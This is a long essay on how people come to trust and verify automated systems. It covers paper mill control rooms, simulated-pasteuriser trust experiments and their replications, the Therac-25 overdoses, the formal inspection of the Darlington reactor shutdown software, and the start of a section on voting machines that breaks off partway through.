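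They even licked the paper and judged its moisture-resistant coating by how fast it absorbed their spit. These tests were too rough to check paper against a customer's specifications, and the mills had proper instruments for that. But the instruments were away from the machine, and Patterson said the mill could have made "10 to 15 tons of rubbish" by the time a result came back.

Patterson tells a story about a former manager who was nearly deaf. One day the manager walked into the noisy machine house and said that one particular bearing, out of about two hundred, had failed. The men inspected it with a strobe light and found that he was right. Patterson thinks the manager felt the vibration. The manager must also have known the machine well enough to tell where it came from.

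This skill took seven to ten years to learn. British papermakers had no formal apprenticeship, and older workers seldom explained their work, so a beginner had to copy them. Most of Krebs's evidence comes from men who were proud of their craft, and people are more likely to remember the bearing a manager found than the ones he missed. The stories show which signs papermakers used, but not how often they read them correctly.

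From the 1950s, mills increasingly enclosed the drying section to save energy and keep workers' hands away from the cylinders. Machines also became too fast for workers to touch the paper safely. Operators could still hear the suction boxes and smell the chlorine, but they had to read the paper's dampness on a display.

### What the operators lost

Shoshana Zuboff, a researcher who later taught at Harvard Business School, studied American mills while this change was still new to the workers. She published the results in 1988 in *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. The workplaces she visited included three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

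In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones collects many of the book's key passages. In these passages, workers who had just moved to the screens felt they could no longer see or touch their work. They spoke of losing control and feeling vulnerable and frustrated. One person quoted in the Christian Science Monitor compared the change to driving with the lights out while somebody else pressed the accelerator.

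Zuboff found "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data" among the operators. One of them said that the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, because he had to know what a number meant before he could learn to trust it. His worry was sensible, because a figure for the dampness of the paper is right only if the sensor works, the signal arrives intact and the program converts it properly. If any of these goes wrong, the screen may show a wrong number that looks as convincing as the correct one. The operators had the same difficulty when they gave commands, because they could press a button without seeing whether anything had moved.

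According to *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of Zuboff's book, operators regained contact with the plant by using closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. They also taught themselves to picture what the symbols on the screen stood for. An engineer explained that an operator who sees a dash on the screen has to connect it with a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high.

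A camera gives the operator evidence independent of the sensor. It can show that a tank is overflowing when the screen shows it half full, although it cannot show how damp the paper is. A mental picture adds no evidence about the tank, but it helps an operator notice an absurd reading. For example, an operator who knows how big a room is will not believe a reading that implies it filled in a minute.

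Office workers had similar doubts. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bank analyst who repeated the computer's calculations by hand, which made a report take almost twice as long. At another bank, a branch kept writing paper tickets after the new system had made them unnecessary, and its operations manager asked, "How else can we be sure the system is correct?" Unlike the analyst, a mill operator behind glass could not check the computer's work himself, because he could not touch the sheet to judge its dampness. Zuboff points out that people find it hard to challenge information when they don't know how the system produced it and have no experience of their own to judge it by.

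### Learning to use the data

Some operators came to understand the process better through the screen than they had on the floor. They had learned what Zuboff called "intellective skill", the ability to reason explicitly from symbols instead of acting on what one sees and feels. Operators first had to work out which part of the plant each figure referred to. Many then began to use the figures to look for trends, relationships and underlying causes. An operator touching the paper can feel that it is damp now, but a record of the past six hours might also show that it gets damp whenever the steam pressure drops.

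At one mill, workers on the production line could at first see the same costs and prices as the managers, and used them to make profitable changes to the process. Zuboff found that managers often felt threatened when workers learned this much. Burton-Jones quotes an operator who thought the managers took over the operators' work on one of the systems because they had more reason than the operators to fear for their jobs. How well operators could learn to judge the data therefore depended partly on what their managers let them see and do.

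Operators could go wrong by refusing to use the system or by depending on it too much. In one case in Zuboff's book, operators did nothing obviously wrong, but performance was disappointing because they would not study the data or experiment with it. The Christian Science Monitor reports that other workers learned to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens. Some had no choice but to depend on a machine they distrusted. One person told Zuboff that if he followed the computer's instructions, the computer was responsible, not him, an attitude that lets a person rely on a machine without deciding whether it deserves trust.

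Patterson told Krebs about a crew that had trained only on a computer before starting up a new paper machine. One night a ridge formed in the wire and a thin spot began to show on the control screen. The crew followed the manual but never left the control room to look. In the morning an experienced papermaker arrived, shut down the machine and changed the wire. The screen's reading was accurate, but the crew did not know enough about papermaking to see what was causing the thin spot.

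Steve Fuller, another Frogmore papermaker, had a much better time with a computer-controlled machine in South Africa in 1985. He had watched the builders put it together, and he reckoned that he and his British colleagues knew where 90 per cent of the pumps and motors were. When a figure changed on the screen, he knew what it referred to. He enjoyed using the instruments and treated them as an addition to his own senses.

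### Perby's disagreement

A 1995 study by Perby, also of pulp production, differed from Zuboff on what operators needed to know. Nilsson describes the disagreement in *Handling the unexpected* (1998). As he reads Zuboff, operators in a control room have to give up the knowledge they gained from manual work and acquire a more abstract kind. Perby thought this described only the period just after automation. She argued that in the long run operators learn to run an automated process by getting back in touch with the physical plant, so their new knowledge is still based on manual work.

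Zuboff's view is closer to Perby's than this summary suggests, because she also wrote that operators must connect the data to real things before they can use it more abstractly. But if Perby is right that operators need this connection permanently, a mill cannot train new ones on screens alone, even after its experienced operators have adapted. The stories about Fuller and the start-up crew support Perby, but there are only two of them, and both come from papermakers who had learned the old way.

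Perby also thought that automation did lasting harm, because operators who seldom go near the plant find it difficult to "see through" the screen. She thought it particularly important for them to be able to tell a real disturbance from a false reading caused by faulty hardware. If the display shows the temperature falling, the operator has to decide whether to add heat or have the sensor repaired, because adding heat when the temperature has not fallen would cause a real disturbance.

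Nilsson found much the same problem at a Swedish chemical plant with nine reactor systems. Two were fully automated, two partly automated and five manual. The sixteen operators rotated among them in three-week periods, so everyone still got practice at manual control. They needed it because, if the power or compressed air failed, they had limited time to make the reactors safe by hand. Yet eight of the eleven operators he interviewed said they needed to know more about what to do in an emergency, and three wanted to know their way around the factory better. These were the operators' opinions, not a test of their ability. The company planned to automate all nine systems, which would give future operators even less practice.

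### The pasteuriser experiments

Zuboff could record whether operators trusted a reading, but she could rarely know whether it was accurate. Researchers who build a simulated plant can decide exactly when it will fail and then see how people respond. Lee and See cite Zuboff's fieldwork as evidence that trust matters in real workplaces, and they also cite a set of laboratory studies. In the best known of these, *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) asked people to run a simulated dairy.

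Muir had adapted a theory of how trust grows between people. It has three parts, which Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, defines for machines:

- Predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation.
- Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole.
- Faith is the expectation that it will cope with future situations that its past behaviour says nothing about.

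Muir expected an operator's trust to build in stages. The operator would first notice that the machine behaved consistently, then conclude that it was dependable, and finally have faith in it. These stages roughly match the performance, process and purpose that Lee and See later described as bases of trust.

The participants were engineering students. On the screen, raw milk ran into a vat, and a pump sent it through a heater to a three-way valve. In Lee's rebuilt version, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went on to the output vat. Cooler milk went back to be reheated, and hotter milk was burnt and went to waste. The students had to produce as much pasteurised milk as they could. They controlled the heater's steam themselves, but they could set the pump by typing commands or leave it in automatic mode, which matched it to the flow of incoming milk.

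Muir and Moray introduced faults into the pump, separately varying how well it controlled the flow and how accurate its display was. Some errors were constant and others variable. An operator can learn to allow for a constant error, as a navigator subtracts a watch's known daily gain, but he cannot correct an error that keeps changing. After each session the students rated how much they trusted the system and how predictable, dependable and competent it seemed, among other qualities. The researchers could compare these ratings with how often the students used automatic mode.

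Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. Students who doubted the pump's display, for example, might also doubt its control of the flow. They used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

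It is often rational to lose trust in a machine over a harmless fault. A fault that does no damage today can still be a sign that a part is wearing out or that the designer made a mistake. The manager at Frogmore presumably wanted to know about the failed bearing before it spoiled any paper. The students would have been wrong only if they lost more trust than the fault justified, and judging that would require knowing how likely it was that something worse would follow.

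The most surprising result was that faith best predicted trust at the start, followed later by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. One likely reason is that people new to a machine have no record to judge it by, so they have to begin with faith. Many later researchers cited the result, and it influenced theories of how people come to trust automation.

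### The replications

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure with a newly programmed pasteuriser but did not reproduce the result. Dependability, not faith, best predicted trust at the start, and it remained the best predictor throughout. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as "failed" in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*.

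Lee's doctoral thesis describes a full replication with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, a larger sample than in the original. Before starting, she calculated that ten people would give her a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting the early link between faith and trust. The calculation has to assume that the link is as strong as the first study found, and small studies often exaggerate effects. It also covers only detecting a link, which is easier than finding out which of three links is strongest.

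Twelve people is a very small sample for ranking predictors of trust such as dependability and faith. As a rough guide, if dependability and trust have a correlation of 0.8 in a sample of twelve, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.94. Faith could have a correlation of 0.7 with trust in the same sample and still be the better predictor in reality. The problem was worse in the original study, which had even fewer people.

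*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two more experiments. The second used engineering students, in case the difference lay in the kind of people taking part. In both, dependability was again the best predictor at first, with predictability and faith becoming important later. This disagrees with both the 1996 result and the 2021 finding that dependability led throughout.

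The replications give good reason to stop citing faith as the usual starting point for trust. The evidence for dependability is stronger but not conclusive, because the teams behind the two papers overlapped and used a reprogrammed version of the simulator. The wording of the questions may also have favored dependability. It means how far one can rely on the whole machine, which is close to what most people mean by trusting it, so one would expect the two ratings to go together.

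Lee's thesis reports an exception from a later experiment with engineering students. Faith was the best predictor of trust when the participants felt they understood how all the parts of the plant worked. There were few students, and the finding needs testing on its own. But it makes sense if "faith" means expecting the machine to cope with something new. A student who understands the heater has a reason for confidence, as Harrison had with his watch, and "faith" is then a misleading name for it.

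### From the simulator to the mill

The failed replication mainly concerns the order in which the three parts come to matter. It does not overturn the findings that people trust automation when they think it is competent and use it more when they trust it. Other results are less secure. Muir and Moray reported that trust changed little with experience, whereas Lee found that it grew with use and could recover after a fault if the machine then ran without errors. She also found that faults had fairly small effects on trust in the pasteuriser, so Muir and Moray's finding about harmless faults may be weaker than it first appeared. Some of these differences may come from the participants, since Lee's students used the automatic controls more than the earlier participants had. She suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s.

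A student at a simulator can show how someone reacts during the first few hours with an unfamiliar machine. The experiment can also separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a mill. An operator who stops using a controller there may distrust it, be angry with his manager or fear for his job. In the laboratory, the researchers can give the pump a fault, change nothing else and watch whether the student takes over by hand.

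But a student who switches off the automatic pump risks only a low score and can switch it back on. A mill operator may have no manual control to return to, or may have to use a system he distrusts because his employer has paid for it. The laboratory finding that people reject automation they distrust therefore applies only where they are free to reject it. Students also lack the years of practice that let a papermaker connect a change in sound with a change in the pulp. Their trust may depend on how dependable the machine seems overall because they know little else about it.

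The finding about monitoring probably carries over best to real mills, because the fieldwork supports it. Students watched the automation less when they trusted it more, and some of Zuboff's workers relied on the screen so completely that they missed problems on the floor. An operator has limited attention, so it is reasonable for him to check a good machine less often. Relying only on the screen is dangerous, because he will then notice a faulty sensor only if its reading is absurd.

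The pasteuriser experiments could not test this properly. The whole plant was on the screen, so students could not visit the floor or touch the product. A better simulation would let participants leave the display to inspect the equipment, but doing so would take time and reduce production. Researchers could then measure how often people go to look, and whether they go when the display is wrong.

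## Safety software in the Therac-25 and at Darlington

A papermaker who doubted the figures on his screen could usually leave the control room and look at the machine. A radiotherapy operator has to stay outside the shielded room while the beam is on, so she depends on what the machine displays.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine, is known to have given six patients massive overdoses. Three of them died of complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could not get AECL's records of how it developed the software, so that part of their account relies on letters and testimony.

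### Interlocks and blown fuses

The Therac-25 was an electron accelerator that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For tumours near the surface, it sent the electrons straight into the patient, and magnets spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could get a huge dose.

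The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks to prevent this. Interlocks are devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, and these worked independently of the computer. The Therac-20's designers had added the computer for convenience to a machine that hospitals had already used without one. AECL built the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and left out many of the interlocks, so software both moved the turntable and checked its position. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for the still older Therac-6, and AECL borrowed some routines from the Therac-20.

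The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to train students. Frank Borger, the physicist there, noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class started, but rarely did so in the months that followed. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents, he experimented and found that beginners were editing the treatment data in odd ways. This set off the same software fault as in the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

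Good interlocks had therefore kept the Therac-20 safe despite its faulty software. Its safety record was poor evidence that a machine with the software but not the interlocks would be safe. The fault had been blowing fuses for years, but nobody had a strong reason to trace it while no patient was getting hurt.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, noticed, and changed it to "e". Leveson and Turner explain what the program did, working from AECL's own description:

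1. When the operator entered "x", the program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. It was supposed to watch for changes to the data during those eight seconds. But the routine that did the watching ran several times, and at the end of its first run it cleared the marker that told it to watch. It ignored any later change.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, went back up, corrected the "x" and returned to the bottom before the magnets were ready.
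4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and set the turntable for electrons.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the first part saw that the operator had finished typing and moved on. It did not look up the settings again, and nothing in the program compared the beam with the turntable.

The machine now had the strong beam for X-rays but the turntable position for electrons. The screen showed the corrected prescription and indicated that everything was ready. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which part of the program finishes first. An operator who took nine seconds to make the correction would not have triggered the fault, so it endangered patients only once operators had become faster.

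The man should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he got between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, in a spot about a centimetre across. The beam overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. It also displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator took this for one of the machine's frequent underdoses and pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she didn't know that her patient was getting up to find help. The beam hit him again, and he died five months later.

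A different fault caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of these passes, while the turntable was still in the mirror position.

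If the keypress came at a random time, the chance of the failure was about 1 in 256. Someone who tested the same step a hundred times would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

### Ten months of denials

The first known overdose occurred in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, ten months before the Tyler fault was discovered. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers said it could not. He eventually estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

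The next accident was at Hamilton, Ontario, in July. The machine stopped five times, and each time its display showed that no dose had been delivered, so the operator kept trying. AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the system that sensed the turntable's position, and told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident, which made any improvement hard to calculate. Leveson and Turner think a software fault is the more likely explanation.

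AECL's figure for the improvement in safety helped mislead a hospital about the cause of a patient's injury. In December a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip, and the staff even considered the wires in her heating pad as a cause. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected the machine because AECL had installed extra safety devices and claimed such a large improvement.

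AECL's 1983 safety analysis had a similar flaw. It used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but justified neither number. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. The figures apparently covered only failures of the computer's hardware, but a reader could easily mistake them for the chance of a wrong beam from any cause.

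The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the accident in March. Even if each patient counts as an independent trial, 500 without an accident shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 170 per patient. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that they knew of no earlier overdoses. An outside firm checked whether the patient had received an electric shock and found no sign that the machine could give a shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and the patient she was treating died within three weeks.

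The people who used the machine also drew the wrong lesson from its frequent minor faults. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety. Harmless faults reduced people's trust in the automation in Muir and Moray's pasteuriser experiments, but operators in the clinics stopped taking the error messages seriously and still trusted the machine, partly because instructors had told them how many safety mechanisms it had.

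Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. With practice, he became fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the malfunction. He succeeded only after Hager told him to type quickly. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

### Putting the hardware back

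AECL first wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with electrical tape. The FDA complained that the letter did not mention danger to patients, declared the machine defective and demanded a proper plan for correcting it. It sent the plan back repeatedly, often because AECL had supplied too little detail about the software. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine until the modifications were ready, and the Canadian authorities did the same.

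The hospitals wanted to judge the software for themselves, but AECL would not give them the code. The company's quality assurance manager said that two outside experts had reviewed it, but could not provide their names. Such an assurance is worth little, because nobody can ask the experts what they looked at.

AECL later hired a consultant to examine the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no path to a wrong result in the code that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex and the time too short for AECL to be confident in it. The company therefore fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. It had already agreed to add a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. This was the best of the changes because the circuit works whatever caused the excessive pulse, so nobody has to find every fault in the program first.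 Edward Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

### How long a test would need to be

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have shown, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the software failed less than about once every 586 hours on average.

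The calculation is short. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Somebody who wants to claim that the true rate is below λ needs a test so long that a program with rate λ would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing it:

e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t ≈ 4.6 ÷ λ.

For the most critical systems, engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. The test then takes about 4.6 billion hours, or some 526,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once cuts this to 526 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded from such figures that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, also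 need far too much testing.

Some safety systems act only in an emergency, so it is useful to measure how likely they are to fail each time one occurs. Engineers call each occasion a demand. If the chance of failure per demand is p, the probability of handling n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes 46,050 demands without a failure. This is feasible, since at one simulated emergency a minute the test would take 32 days.

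Both results depend on assumptions that are easily broken, and the same assumptions limit statistical certification of AI systems. The program must not change during testing, so strictly the count starts again after every correction. The demands must be independent and must resemble those the system will meet in use, in both kind and proportion. Tests of the Therac-25 by slow typists would not have met this condition. Somebody must also notice every failure, which is difficult when the machine reports an enormous dose as a small one.

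Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how reliable a program can be expected to be when it has not yet failed. With no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. One way to get this result is to assume at first that every possible failure rate is equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of s more is then t ÷ (t + s), which is one half when s equals t and only about 9 per cent when s is ten times t.

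People usually have other evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar programs, which can justify more confidence in a program. But Littlewood and Strigini found that even combining several kinds of evidence fell far short of showing that a program met the highest reliability targets.

Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, so that one can do the job if the other fails. If each version fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If the second version fails on one in ten of the demands where the first fails, both fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli therefore questioned the assumption of independence.

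### The shutdown computers at Darlington

Each of the four reactors at the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has two emergency shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing solution. Earlier Canadian stations had used computers to monitor such systems, but at Darlington software alone determined when to shut the reactor down. AECL developed the systems for Ontario Hydro, the public utility that owned the station.

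The two systems used different computers and different programming languages. Each system had three channels and shut the reactor down if two of them signaled a shutdown. This protected well against broken hardware but less well against programming errors, because all three channels in a system ran the same software.

The Atomic Energy Control Board, Canada's nuclear regulator, said in 1982 that it had no objection in principle to computers. Its audits over the next few years found that the developers had not always followed their own plan and had begun writing code before issuing the specification. In 1987 it hired the software engineer David Parnas. He found the documents so poor that nobody could tell whether the software was adequate, and he recommended a redesign.

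Ontario Hydro and AECL refused to rewrite the program because it had a good history and rewriting it might introduce new errors, as corrections can. But Parnas's objection was that people could not check the program, and more months without a failure would not let them check it.

The regulator's staff had good reason to doubt that testing software was enough. Asmis, who directed the responsible division at the Board, explains their thinking in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, where he calls software testing "purely anecdotal". Engineers test a reactor's containment building at 1.15 times the pressure it has to withstand, much as inspectors once tested boilers by pumping in cold water. If the building holds, they can expect it to hold at every lower pressure too. A software test gives no such assurance, because software may work at two nearly identical settings and fail at one in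 between.

Statistics can support a claim about software failures if the tests are a random sample of real emergencies. Ontario Hydro added random tests that fed the computers simulated sequences of changing readings. To be realistic, the tests also had to cover a long history, because the program kept data from one cycle to the next and its response could depend on what had happened long before. Developers and consultants debated whether to restart the program periodically, which would limit how much history the tests had to cover. Parnas doubted the tests already running at Darlington. When he asked to see a result, he found a discrepancy that nobody had noticed, because the staff checking the results by hand were several months behind.

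### Three teams and their tables

In January 1989 Parnas proposed breaking the deadlock by having Ontario Hydro keep the program but check all of it against its requirements. The best source on what followed is *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993). It draws on interviews with people on several sides, though the regulator paid for part of the study.

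One team rewrote the English requirements as tables that listed every possible condition and the correct output for each. A second team worked only from the code and made tables of what it did. A third team compared the two sets of tables and had to show that they agreed.

An invented example shows how this can reveal an error. Suppose a system must signal a shutdown when power reaches 110 per cent of normal, cancel the signal below 105 per cent, and otherwise keep its last decision, but the programmer has written "more than 110" instead of "110 or more".

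| Power (per cent of normal) | What the requirements say | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 110 | Signal a shutdown | Signals a shutdown |
| Exactly 110 | Signal a shutdown | Keeps the last decision |
| 105 to just under 110 | Keep the last decision | Keeps the last decision |
| Below 105 | Cancel the signal | Cancels the signal |

A tester might try 109 and 111 and miss the error, but the comparison covers every reading. Having different people make the two sets of tables also matters, because someone who already knows what a program should do can easily read that into the code.

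The real tables were very long. In *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides, the retired Ontario Hydro engineer Kelly gives the example of a routine that averages readings from twelve detectors. The routine has 34 lines of code, not counting comments and declarations, and its tables would take up about 21 pages. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders.

Staff did nearly all the work by hand, with ordinary spreadsheets. Parnas had advised that inspectors need quiet, regular breaks and open discussion of the results. At its peak, the work involved 25 to 30 people. Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. The work always seemed to be two weeks from finished, and one contractor who came for six weeks stayed almost ten months.

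The regulator had far fewer staff than the companies it supervised and normally only audited their procedures. This time its consultant, Richard Taylor, spent a month or two learning the notation and then checked the proofs. He ended up writing many of his own, and when his results disagreed with Ontario Hydro's, the regulator asked why. Very few experts who have vouched for a machine have repeated the inspection so thoroughly.

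Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, later co-author of the Therac-25 study, to review the code. She assumed that the software had already done something dangerous and worked backwards through the program to see how it could have happened. Her analysis included programming errors, which AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 had left out. Kelly says the regulator did not accept this analysis as a substitute for the tables.

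### What the inspection found

The licence for full power came in February 1990. By then the tables had exposed discrepancies between the code and the requirements, but the participants disagree about how serious they were. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. In their own assessment, Craigen and colleagues mention safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version and none in the final one. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety problem.

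Leveson's analysis found no error that could have led to a dangerous state, but Ontario Hydro made 42 changes because of it and, by her account, felt safer with the result. Ontario Hydro's safety division considered each discrepancy found by comparing the tables, and the code changed only if there was a safety concern.

Participants disagreed about which parts of the work had been useful. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements, thought that turning them into tables took little effort and made them much clearer. He thought the proofs added hardly anything except the regulator's agreement. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code, valued the tables because they forced people to study the code closely, which in his experience nobody outside the development group had ever done.

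### Was it excessive?

Craigen and colleagues estimated that the inspection took 35 person-years and cost about C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly gives the cost as at least $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. He got the lower figure by multiplying 60 by 60 by 52 by 100, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. His calculation is rough, and the figure from Craigen and colleagues' survey is probably more reliable because they interviewed the people in charge only two years later. By any of these estimates, the inspection cost far more than the C$1 million that Ontario Hydro had hoped to save by using computers.

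The survey estimates that the delay lasted at least two or three months, and perhaps a year. Ontario Hydro was paying C$20 million a month in interest, so even a two-month delay cost more than Kelly's highest figure for the inspection. The software was only one cause, as the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings. Replacing the computers with a conventional system would not have helped, because obtaining the hardware would have taken a year.

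Kelly argues that all this money bought "no increase in safety". He says the inspectors took enormous care over the tables but ignored the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), timing and arithmetic. They also focused more on whether the software met its written requirements than on whether those requirements would keep the reactor safe.

His last point is the best one. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, and a program can match bad requirements perfectly. The analysis gave some protection against this because it worked backwards from dangerous events. Asmis's answer about the compiler is reasonable. The regulator relied on the compiler's long record in service and on tests of the finished system, and saved the closest inspection for code that people had written by hand from informal English.

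Kelly's larger claim is harder to accept. If Parnas was right about the major error, the inspection made the software safer by finding it. Even if the program had contained no errors from the start, nobody had good grounds for saying so in 1987, and the regulator could not responsibly license it on the developers' confidence alone.

Ontario Hydro had a fairer complaint about timing. No accepted standard for safety software existed when AECL wrote the program, and Ontario Hydro felt that the rules had changed during the project. It was also annoyed that the regulator, in its licence letter, called the software acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term" and asked for a redesign. Kelly found it absurd to prove a program correct and then have to rewrite it. The regulator wanted the redesign because the proof covered only one version. Engineers would eventually need to change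 the program, and its structure would make every change hard to check.

Parnas thought that rewriting the software first would have shortened the inspection. The utility, AECL and the regulator later agreed on a process in which developers write mathematical requirements at the start and check each stage against the one before. Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, describe thirteen years of adapting the academic methods so that ordinary engineers would accept them. The software that controls the reactor in normal operation never went through such an inspection. The regulator did not demand one, because the method was too laborious and the two shutdown systems were there in case the control software failed.

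## Voting machines and counts that the public can check

The inspectors at Darlington had to satisfy only one regulator, which could hire an expert to repeat their proofs, but an election count has to satisfy millions of people, including those who voted for the loser. The loser's voters have a motive to doubt the count and little reason to trust experts whom the government chose, since the governing party may have won.

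The secret ballot makes the count harder to check. A bank customer who suspects a mistake can compare her statement with her receipts, because the bank records which payments were hers. A voting machine must not keep a record that links a person to a vote. If a voter could prove how he voted, he could sell his vote, or his employer could demand the proof. He therefore cannot follow his vote through the machine or show that the machine got it wrong.

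### What an observer can see

In a hand count, each voter marks a paper ballot in private and drops it into a box in public. An observer can check that the box is empty in the morning, watch it all day and then watch people sort and count the ballots. She does not know who cast which ballot, but she can see whether each one goes on the right pile, and she only needs to be able to read and count. If someone disputes the total, officials can count the ballots again.

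Lever machines, which many American polling places used in the twentieth century, recorded votes without paper ballots. The voter moved a lever beside a name, and the machine advanced that candidate's counter by one. Germany authorised similar machines from the 1960s. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) describes how the voter pressed a button or put a token into a slot. Observers could check that the counters stood at zero before voting and read them afterwards. They could not watch the counters during voting, because they would have seen how each person voted. If a worn gear failed to turn, a mechanic might find the fault later, but nobody could recover the uncounted votes.

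A fully electronic machine hides even the counters. The voter presses keys or touches a screen, and a program stores the vote and adds up the totals.

| Method | What an observer sees of the count | What remains for a recount |
|---|---|---|
| Hand count | People reading and sorting each ballot | The ballots |
| Lever machine | The counters before and after voting | The totals only |
| Fully electronic machine | A printed or displayed total | Records written by the machine's own software |
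| Paper ballots and a scanner | A printed or displayed total | The ballots |

### The German judgment

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people in five states voted on electronic machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, and a small display showed their choice. The machines stored the votes on removable memory modules and kept no paper record. Two people challenged the election, and the case reached the Federal Constitutional Court.

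The government could point to several checks on the machines. Germany's national institute for measurement had examined samples, and the Interior Ministry had approved the design. The manufacturer, Nedap, had to declare that each machine was identical to the approved sample, and it sealed the software inside. Towns stored the machines and checked that they worked before the election. But the ministry would not release the test reports, saying they contained Nedap's trade secrets. It argued that ballot boxes were open to fraud too, and that letting everyone verify every technical detail was too much to ask.

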